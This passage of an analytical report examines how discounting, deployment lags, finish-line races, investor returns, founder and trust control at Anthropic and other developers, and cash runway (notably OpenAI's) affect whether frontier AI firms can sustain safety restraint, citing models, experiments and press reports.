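The discount rate also cancels out in a related model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. Advancing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so firms that stop keep their profits and face no further risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would take it if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Both limits depend on how the percentage increase in profits from another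 moment of development compares with the chance that it causes a disaster. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison because the extra profit and the potential loss apply to the same stream of future income.

### The gap between internal and deployed models

A company can use a model internally for some time before outsiders know how capable it is. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed deployment lag L, so a firm can race in secret while its rival continues to pace. When the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L. If both then race, the firm keeps that lead.

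If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. If it stays between the two cutoffs, pacing is possible only if the lag is no longer than L*, the lag at which racing in secret is worth exactly as much as pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh define L* by an equation, which has a simple solution when the hazard is constant. The solution and the numbers that follow are not in their paper. They come from a separate calculation with its formulas:

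e^(−ρL*) = [(1 − g)α − h]/[(1 − g)β] × [r − (α − β) + h]/[r − g(α − β)],

where ρ = r − (α − βg) + h. This ρ is the effective discount rate of a firm that races in secret. Its profits grow at α − βg while the rival still paces, and h counts in full because nothing survives a disaster. The right-hand side plays the part of δ*, although here it depends slightly on the discount rate.

With h = 0.9, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 per unit of time, a discount rate of r = 3 gives ρ = 2.4 and a right-hand side of 0.232, so the longest lag that sustains pacing is about 0.61 time units. At r = 4, ρ is 3.4, the right-hand side is 0.223, and the longest lag is about 0.44. If a time unit is ten years, these values match the earlier example, and the longest lag is 6.1 years at a discount rate of 30 percent a year and 4.4 years at 40 percent. Raising the discount rate by a third therefore shortens the longest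 lag by more than a quarter.

Limits of several years would hardly constrain anyone, but they shrink quickly when profits depend mainly on being ahead. Suppose a firm's own racing raises its profits by 200 percent a year, while its rival's racing lowers them by 190 percent. If both race, profits still grow by 10 percent a year, as before. With a hazard of 20 percent a year and g at 0.5, pacing survives a lag of up to six and a half months at a discount rate of 30 percent, but only five months at 40 percent. In such a market, a few months of secret progress can destroy an agreement between fairly impatient developers.

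Fudenberg and Koh point out that an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag. But joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so even perfect transparency would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it. Delay has a similar effect in *Racing to Ruin*. If a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to learn of it in time, both may keep going until disaster is certain. This could not happen if each firm saw the other stop immediately.

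### Races with a finish line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms never reach a date after which good conduct stops mattering. In other models of AI races, the race ends, and patience has a different effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. A lab receives its reward at the end if no catastrophe has happened. The reward includes a chance at a large commercial prize, and that chance is higher the earlier the lab finishes relative to its rivals.

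With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing labs each spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same share for all three to maximize their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures depend heavily on judgments, including the 75 percent, that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

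Discounting seems to explain little of the difference. Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard over the takeoff period for a lab to accept it. Under a common rule, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate (3 percent a year). For a racing lab, it is 8.3 points. Discounting contributes 0.25 of these, the fact that each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research, which makes its large contribution partly an assumption.

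Impatience would matter more at the discount rates considered elsewhere. If the labs discounted by 20 percent a year and the contest stayed the same, a racing lab would demand a reduction of 12.5 points instead of 8.3. Gan finds that adding a fourth lab raises the required reduction to 10.6 points, which is already enough to push research to its maximum of 95 percent of computing power. The takeoff period would then last less than 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would still limit research to at most about 3 percent of computing power, even at the 20 percent discount rate.

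The prize also matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent and recalibrates the model, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if it reduces the risk by only 1.7 percentage points. More than two fifths of that figure comes from discounting and from ignoring the danger to others. Impatience could therefore be an important cause of racing if the labs face a moderate risk.

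Patience cannot support an agreement in this model because each lab chooses only once. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. Risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion model of a single lab, treats the horizon as a deadline. It allows 30 months for takeoff, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay, which is roughly how long a rival might need to catch up. To keep the hazard under a monthly ceiling, the lab needs at least 17 months of safety research, even if it uses all its computing power for it. If safety research is only a little more than half as productive as assumed, or less, the lab cannot both meet the deadline and stay under the ceiling. Even a perfectly patient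 developer could be in this position, unable to wait longer without losing its lead.

In an older group of models, the horizon is the length of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two players who need W rounds of development to dominate some field of AI. Careful players advance at speed 1 and give up some payoff each round for safety. Careless players skip safety measures and advance at a higher speed, s, but lose everything with probability p. The players share a small benefit each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize, B.

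When the race is short, the prize B is worth far more than the benefits along the way. Two careful players who finish together after W rounds then each earn B/2W per round. Two careless players move s times as fast but lose everything with probability p, so each earns (1 − p)sB/2W on average. Both are better off being careful if p > 1 − 1/s. But a careless player facing a careful one wins the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round. If the rival is equally likely to be either type, being careful is the better choice only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). For a careless player who is 50 percent faster, these thresholds for p are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, carelessness spreads in the simulations, although everyone would do better if all were careful.

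This result holds when the model also includes players who start carefully and then copy their rival, because a careless rival gains a lead in the first round that later copying does not remove.

At a 60 percent risk of losing everything, careless players dominate a race of 100 rounds, but careful players dominate a race of a million. With a prize of 10,000, winning is worth about 100 per round in the short race but only 0.01 in the long one, while the shared benefit is 4 per round in both. In some long races, players even take fewer risks than would be best for all of them.

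Patience does not change in this model, even though the result looks like an effect of patience. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the payoffs of the same game and averages earnings over all the rounds without discounting, so the millionth round counts as much as the first. The players copy whoever is earning more and do not plan ahead. The simulations can therefore show what happens when the prize is further away, but not how a company that cares little about the future would behave. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead change who competes with whom, and find less carelessness when a few players have many more competitors than the rest.

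### Experiments with people and language models

Two groups of researchers have studied how people play the race between Safe and Unsafe development described earlier. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses 338 people who played in pairs online. The player whose company had advanced further won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. Only players who won or tied then risked losing all their earnings. The researchers set this risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent for a player who always chose Unsafe.

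Companies are strongly tempted to choose Unsafe because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 each. With the maximum risk at 60 percent, a company that chooses Unsafe just once against a rival that always chooses Safe can expect about 103. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27.

The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later analysis, which was not preregistered, looked at players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe. Their odds of choosing Unsafe next were over 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

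The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without that control). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

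The experiment does not test patience, since the chance of another round after the fifth was 0.8 for everyone. To test it, researchers would have to vary that chance while keeping the prize and the risks fixed, much as Dal Bó and Fréchette did with the prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the company that suffered it, so players had no reason to hold back for fear that a joint race might harm both. Adding a disaster that hurts both companies would make the game more like the one Fudenberg and Koh analyse.

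*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the race with language models under the same ending rule, so it does not test patience either. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Two Claude models chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time.

The models' choices are hard to interpret. In a test of its understanding of the game, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly in 97 percent of cases but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 percent. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time if the prompt described the company's executive as cautious, and 63 percent if it described the executive as liking risk. Choices that change this much with the description of an executive are poor evidence of how patient real executives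 are.

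## What investors demand and who controls the company

Experiments can show how people respond to a given discount rate, but not what rate the managers of a real AI developer apply. The cost of capital, the yearly return that investors expect for their money, is one starting point for estimating that rate. If shareholders could earn 12 percent elsewhere at similar risk, a company that discounts at 12 percent values later profits as its shareholders would.

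### The return investors demand

Managers often use higher rates than their shareholders would. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, found that the heads of large American companies required an average return of 12.2 percent a year after inflation from new projects, well above what shareholders had typically earned. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that executives mentioned in conference calls with investors. When a company's cost of capital fell, its discount rate usually fell by much less, so the gap between the two widened over the years as capital became cheaper. An estimate of r taken only from financial markets is therefore likely to be too low, although some managers may set a high rate only to offset overoptimistic forecasts.

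Venture funds appear to be far more impatient. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found that they required an average return of 31 percent a year. This is what an investment must earn if it goes well, and venture capitalists set it that high because many investments fail. Using 0.31 as r and then adding a hazard rate for the company's failure would therefore count the same risk twice.

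Suppose a fund wants to earn an average of 12 percent a year over seven years, and each of its companies either succeeds or loses everything. At 31 percent a year, a successful investment grows to 6.6 times its original value, while 12 percent a year requires only 2.2 times. The fund therefore meets its goal if one company in three succeeds, which corresponds to a failure hazard of about 16 percent a year. Expressed as a continuous rate, the 31 percent target is 27 percent, of which 11 percent is for waiting and 16 percent is for failure. Adding the hazard again would raise the effective discount rate to 43 percent and cut the planning horizon from 3.7 years to 2.3. With the payoffs used earlier, restraint over a fault that takes eighteen months to surface is worthwhile at rates up to 34 percent, so counting the hazard twice would wrongly suggest that restraint isn't worthwhile for this developer.

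It is better to remove the risk of failure from a venture fund's target return and account for it separately, because a failure that wipes out the investors may harm the managers more or less than it harms the investors. The target also allows for later funding rounds that reduce the fund's share, which has nothing to do with patience. Metrick and Yasuda's textbook *Venture Capital and the Finance of Innovation* puts the cost of venture capital at about 15 percent a year.

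Interest rates on risky debt include the same allowance for failure. Anthropic can pay its supplier Broadcom for chips with notes. Interest on these notes compounds at 9 percent, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Shareholders get paid after lenders, so they should expect a higher return than Broadcom does. But Broadcom's expected return is below 9 percent if Anthropic might default, and Broadcom may have accepted a low rate because it also profits from selling the equipment. The 9 percent is therefore only a rough guide to the minimum return shareholders would demand.

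Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, aim for much lower returns. Norway's government assumes that its oil fund will earn 3 percent a year after inflation, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic, judges its returns over twenty years. These figures apply to whole portfolios, which include bonds and shares in stable companies. A fund that accepts 3 percent overall has no reason to accept 3 percent from an AI developer when it could earn more elsewhere at the same risk. It does have the advantage that it can wait out a bad year without having to sell.

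Analysts usually estimate the return that public shareholders require by adding a risk premium to the return on safe government debt. If safe debt pays 4 percent, the stock market is expected to return 5 percentage points more, and an AI developer's shares move 1.5 times as much as the market, shareholders should require 4 + 1.5 × 5 = 11.5 percent. These inputs are assumptions, and the last is hard to estimate for a newly listed company.

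Large technology companies that invest in AI developers often earn money from them in other ways. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent. Both also sell it computing capacity, so they could accept a modest return on the shares if the investment brought them a large customer. But they also gain when Anthropic grows quickly and buys more computing power. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If a longer test made Anthropic miss such a target, it could lose funding as well as sales, which would increase the gain from cutting corners, T − R, without changing r.

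The last column below gives rough estimates of r before inflation is subtracted, with the risk of failure left out.

| Funder | What it asks for | How long it can stay | Plausible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | About 31% a year from a success | About ten years | 12 to 15% |
| Sovereign wealth fund | 3 to 4% after inflation on its whole portfolio | Decades | 10 to 13% |
| Technology company | A return on its shares, plus sales to the developer | As long as the business relationship lasts | 10 to 15% |
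| Public shareholders | About 10 to 12% a year | From minutes to decades | 10 to 12% |

The funders differ much less than their stated targets suggest once the failure risk is removed. If nothing could end the game and the stakes did not grow, all of them would be patient enough to deter a fault that surfaces within three years, which requires a discount rate of at most 17 percent. None would meet the 5 percent limit for a fault that takes ten years to surface.

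### How long investors stay

A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years, although it can often get an extension of two or three. A fund that buys shares in its fourth year therefore has about six years to sell them. It may still care about what happens to the company after that, because buyers will pay less for the shares if they can see that the developer has neglected safety and will suffer for it. A short holding period makes a company less patient only if buyers cannot see the neglect, or if the fund needs to sell by a certain date for reasons of its own.

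Some venture funds have reason to push companies to go public early. In *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry*, Gompers (1996) studied American companies that went public with venture backing. Companies backed by young venture firms were nearly two years younger when they listed than those backed by established firms, and they sold their shares at a larger discount to the price the shares soon reached. Young venture firms need a visible success to raise their next fund, so they accept a lower share price in exchange for an earlier listing.

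Barrot (2017), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, compared investments by how much of the fund's life remained. Funds with more time left chose younger companies and held them longer, and those companies later added more patents. Part of the difference in patents may come from which companies the funds chose, since a fund with eight years left can back a research project that a fund with three years left would avoid, even if neither influences the research afterwards.

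These studies mostly concern small companies that depend on a few investors. A large frontier developer can replace an investor that wants to leave, and a stock-market listing lets venture funds sell without the company's help. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture*. Its venture backers' deadlines should now have less influence on its plans. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other business partners bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. They can leave even sooner than the venture funds, because no rule stops them from selling at once, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for shareholders.

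### Who decides at Anthropic

Investors' patience affects safety only if investors can influence the people who make safety decisions. Most of Anthropic's investors have little formal power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and employees | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
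| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders can fill all three if they agree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, fills the other four. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing warns that this may lead to decisions that conflict with "short,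 medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Suppose the board wants to delay a model by six months and the share price falls. Public shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot replace any director against the founders' wishes. Amazon and Google cannot vote on the delay, although their contracts may give them other influence. If the founders object to the delay, the four directors chosen by the trust can outvote the other three.

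The founders could then try to remove the trust. All seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights must consent to dissolving it, so any one founder can block the move, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* But Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the two groups together can overrule the trust. Outsiders could do little to check the rules before the listing. In October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

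The trustees have no shares, so the rate economists recommend for public decisions with effects far in the future is a better guide to their patience than the cost of capital. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed about 200 experts on this rate and found a median of 2 percent a year after inflation. A trustee who discounted at 2 percent could care about a fault that takes ten years to surface, provided the risk of losing control before then was small.

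The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, according to Zinner, so investors cannot vote them out. But even patient trustees would have to notice the danger, and they depend on directors and staff to tell them about the models. The trust had four members at the time of the filing: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

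Formal power over a company may also be of little use against people the company cannot function without. In 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its directors had no duty to increase profits. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Anthropic's trustees might face similar pressure if they tried to stop a release that most of the staff wanted.

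### Control without ownership

The founders can keep control of the general vote without keeping most of their shares. Each can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the time of the listing before losing a say in the Class F share, Mint reports. Four founders are enough to decide an ordinary question. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

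The founders have so far planned to sell few of their shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held about 240 million shares before the listing and was to sell about 3.4 million, or 1.4 percent. At the offer price, each founder's remaining stake is worth nearly $20 billion, so a scandal that lowered the share price by 10 percent would cost each almost $2 billion. A founder who had used the full 98 percent allowance would lose only about $40 million but would have the same voting power.

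Selling shares weakens deterrence in the same way as a lower chance of detection. Suppose someone involved in a decision sells a fraction f of their shares after the company cuts a corner and before anyone finds out. They then bear the later loss on only the remaining 1 − f, so 1 − f replaces q, the probability of detection, in the earlier formula for δ*. With the earlier payoffs and a lag of one year, the highest discount rate at which restraint is worthwhile is as follows.

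| Fraction sold before the fault surfaces | δ* | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 51% a year |
| 10% | 0.63 | 47% a year |
| 50% | 0.75 | 29% a year |
| 80% | 0.88 | 13% a year |
| 98% | 0.99 | 1% a year |

The calculation covers only money. A founder who has sold nearly all their shares may still fear public disgrace or the loss of influence over a technology they consider dangerous. Founders who sell may also find it easier to accept a fall in the share price, which helps when a safety measure is expensive. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the pledges are not binding. A founder who cares about what a charity can do with the money still has a reason to protect the company's value until the charity sells the donated shares.

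The 10 percent row is the most relevant to employees at first. NPR reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity. In 2025, staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 percent of their shares back to the company, but for no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. As employees become free to sell more, they will have less to lose from a fault that takes years to surface. Those who expect to sell soon also have a reason to oppose a delay that would lower the share price before they do.

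### Control at other developers

OpenAI's structure also separates control from most of the ownership, but the controlling body has a large financial stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the business and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under commitments to the attorney general of Delaware, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation is meant to last indefinitely, so it could be very patient. But it relies on the value of its OpenAI shares to fund charitable work, whereas Anthropic's trust gains nothing when Anthropic's shares rise.

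At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares carry none. Together the two founders have slightly more than half the votes but own far less than half of the company. A Class B share generally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so Page and Brin lose votes as they sell their Class B shares. Unlike Anthropic's founders, they therefore cannot give up nearly all their financial exposure and keep control.

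xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, which listed earlier in 2026. The Straits Times contrasts the two listings: SpaceX's concentrated power in Elon Musk, while Anthropic's spread it among seven people. At xAI, the estimate of r therefore rests largely on one person's preferences, which can change suddenly. If Musk died or left, nobody could assume that his successor would be equally patient, so his departure belongs among the events that could change the game. At Anthropic, the departure of one founder would matter less.

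### Whether a listing makes companies impatient

Many critics of stock markets believe that shareholders force managers to think about the next quarter. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) shows how this could happen even if investors are rational. In the paper's model, managers can raise current profits at the expense of later ones in ways that investors cannot see. Investors treat high profits as a sign that the company will stay profitable, so the share price rises by more than the extra profit.

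In an invented example, skipping a safety study adds $1 million to this year's profit but causes later losses worth $3 million today, so the company's true value falls by $2 million. Investors see only the higher profit, expect it to last, and add $10 million to the company's market value. A manager who gives weight w to the current share price and 1 − w to the company's true value will skip the study if 10w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/6.

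Investors in Stein's model learn to expect such behavior, so they discount reported profits and on average pay the right price. But a manager who pays for the study then looks less successful than managers who skip it. Each manager therefore has a reason to skip it, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. The pressure disappears if investors can see the study and judge what it is worth. Share prices therefore make managers less patient mainly about faults that take a long time to surface, which are also the hardest to deter.

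Executives admit to similar behavior. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 executives in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. To meet an earnings target, about 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if that meant losing some value.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested less and responded less when their opportunities improved. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react strongly to news about profits, as Stein's model predicts. However, the data mainly covered buildings, equipment and acquisitions, and included little about research.

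Other comparisons suggest the opposite. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) studied natural gas producers, whose opportunities depend on a gas price they can all see. Listed companies responded more strongly to changes in that price, probably because they could raise money more easily. In *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, Feldman and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns and found that listed companies invested more relative to their size, especially in research.

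The amount spent on research may be a poor measure of patience. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew. To separate the effect of going public from other differences between the companies, he used stock market swings shortly after filing, which led some companies to withdraw. After companies went public, their own inventions became less influential, judged by later citations to their patents, and many of their best inventors left. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from others.

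Bernstein's result seems the most relevant to a frontier developer because it concerns companies that depend on skilled researchers who suddenly become rich. But none of these studies measures whether a company would delay a product for safety, and few of the companies had anything like Anthropic's protection from shareholders. Nobody can replace Anthropic's board by buying up its public shares. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms if the Class F share lapses. A new majority of shareholders would therefore still need time to replace the directors in the seats they control.

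Founder control may not by itself make a company patient. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over the next three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of this gap may reflect the companies' prospects, because founders of promising companies can demand more votes. Three years is also too short to show how a company treats dangers that take longer to appear.

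At Anthropic, the share price can still affect decisions through employees, whose wealth now changes with it daily, and through the company's need for money. Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing power than it can pay for with money from the listing, so it may have to sell more shares. Investors cannot vote down a safety delay, but they can insist on a lower price for those shares. But a listing also lets a developer raise money from far more people, who will accept a lower return because they can sell at any time. This lowers r, even if a daily share price makes managers less willing to pay for precautions that investors cannot see.

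## Cash burn, runway and the risk of running out

A developer that cannot pay its bills may have to close, sell itself or stop training frontier models, and its managers then lose most of what a good safety record would have earned them. Outsiders can estimate the hazard rate of running out of money from the company's accounts and its prospects of raising more.

### From accounts to a hazard rate

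Runway is the time until a company's cash runs out. It equals the company's cash divided by its net burn, the amount by which cash payments exceed cash receipts in a year. Net burn can be very different from the company's reported loss.

OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion and its net loss was $38.5 billion, according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, who saw leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified. The net loss was larger mainly because of a $41.6 billion charge for the rising value of convertible interests and warrants, which give investors a claim on the company's shares. When a company becomes more valuable, these claims do too, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. (The charge exceeds the net loss because OpenAI assigned part of its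 total loss to other owners.)

OpenAI burned only about $8 billion in cash that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays figures from documents leaked to The Information, a technology news site. Part of the gap between this figure and the operating loss probably comes from paying employees in shares and paying suppliers late. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.6 billion at the end of the year.

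According to the same documents, OpenAI had about $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025, before its next funding round. Its runway depends heavily on which cash-burn figure one uses.

| Measure | Amount | Runway from $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss in 2025 | $38.5 billion | 1.0 year |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $20.9 billion | 1.9 years |
| Cash burned in 2025 | $8 billion | 5.0 years |
| Burn that OpenAI forecast for 2026 and 2027 | $25 billion, then $57 billion | 1.3 years |

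The last row is the most useful, because a company that plans to triple its cash burn can't cover five years of spending from its reserves. The cash figure is also uncertain. Zitron reports that OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. That lower cash figure would shorten the runway in the last row to about a year.

The end of the runway is dangerous only if nobody supplies more money. If the runway is Y years and the chance that the next funding round fails is k, the average hazard rate over the runway is

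h = −ln(1 − k)/Y.

| Runway | 5% chance of failure | 20% chance of failure | 50% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% a year | 22% a year | 69% a year |
| 2 years | 3% a year | 11% a year | 35% a year |
| 4 years | 1% a year | 6% a year | 17% a year |

For a fault that takes three years to surface, the limit on a developer's effective discount rate is 17 percent. A developer with a discount rate of 12 percent therefore exceeds the limit if its annual risk of running out of cash is above 5 percent. This assumes that nothing else could end the game and that the stakes do not grow.

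An average risk of failure does not show when failure is likely. A company with two years of cash is unlikely to fail next month, so the risk hardly affects how its managers weigh a fault that would surface within a year. The risk has its full effect on faults that would surface after the money runs out. In practice, the critical date comes before the cash reaches zero, because suppliers and employees start to leave once they expect the company to fail.

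A company may also survive a failed round. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, The Decoder reports. Each figure is more than the cash it expected to burn that year, so in principle it could stop burning cash by training far less. Its customers would then start to move to better models, and it might still have to pay for computing capacity it had reserved, but it could probably survive for some time by selling older models. The surviving share s would then be above zero in its relationship with customers but close to zero in its relationship with other frontier developers, because it would no longer be competing at the frontier.

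### OpenAI's forecasts and its runway

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of how much cash it will need. The first large revision came in the third quarter of 2025, when it raised its expected cash burn through 2029 to $115 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. OpenAI revised the forecast again in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the Financial Times saw a company presentation in September with a forecast of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, down from the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May.

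Adding up the yearly figures in the older forecasts makes all five comparable.

| Date of forecast | Total cash flow, 2026 to 2030 | First year of positive cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +$14 billion | 2029 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −$69 billion | 2030 |
| February 2026 | −$179 billion | 2030 |
| May 2026 | −$305 billion | Not reported |
| September 2026 | −$278 billion | Not reported |

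All of these forecasts are leaks, the first three reported by The Information and the last two by the Financial Times. *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (The Straits Times; the headline is in Singapore dollars) says that OpenAI declined to comment on the September figures. Companies write such forecasts partly to persuade investors, who may accept a large cash burn if it seems to lead to a large business.

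The September forecast is sensitive to revenue. OpenAI expected to take in $840 billion over the five years and to spend $856 billion on computing and $262 billion on everything else. If revenue were 10 percent lower and spending did not change, the cash burn would rise by 30 percent, to $362 billion. OpenAI's estimates of its current revenue have been unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

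OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. The Financial Times reported that this money could run out in 2028, and a rough calculation gives the same year. If all of the promised money arrives, it adds up to $162 billion with the $40 billion from the end of 2025. At the yearly burn in the February forecast, that lasts until late 2028. The September forecast adds about $99 billion of burn, and if that is spread evenly over the years, the money lasts until the spring of 2028. The runway from November 2026 is therefore about eighteen months to two years.

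The latest funding round added little to OpenAI's runway. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to $15–20 billion as investors grew more worried about spending on AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The company had received $11 billion by November 6. At the burn rate implied for 2028, about $105 billion a year, that would last less than six weeks, and the full $20 billion would last about ten weeks.

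Yet investors valued the company 47 percent higher than in March, so the smaller round is weak evidence that OpenAI will soon be unable to raise money. Revenue also rose by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while the adjusted operating loss rose only from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors, reported in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so it is a somewhat better guide to cash than the full operating loss.

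OpenAI still needs roughly another $100 billion to carry out its plans through 2030, even if everything goes as forecast. The chance that it cannot raise enough to stay at the frontier can't be calculated from its accounts, so it has to be a judgment. A 10 percent chance over two years is a hazard of about 5 percent a year, and a 25 percent chance over eighteen months is about 19 percent a year. A middle estimate of 15 percent over twenty-one months gives 9 percent a year. If OpenAI's managers are more optimistic than this, the hazard in their effective discount rate is lower.

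### Anthropic's cash and commitments

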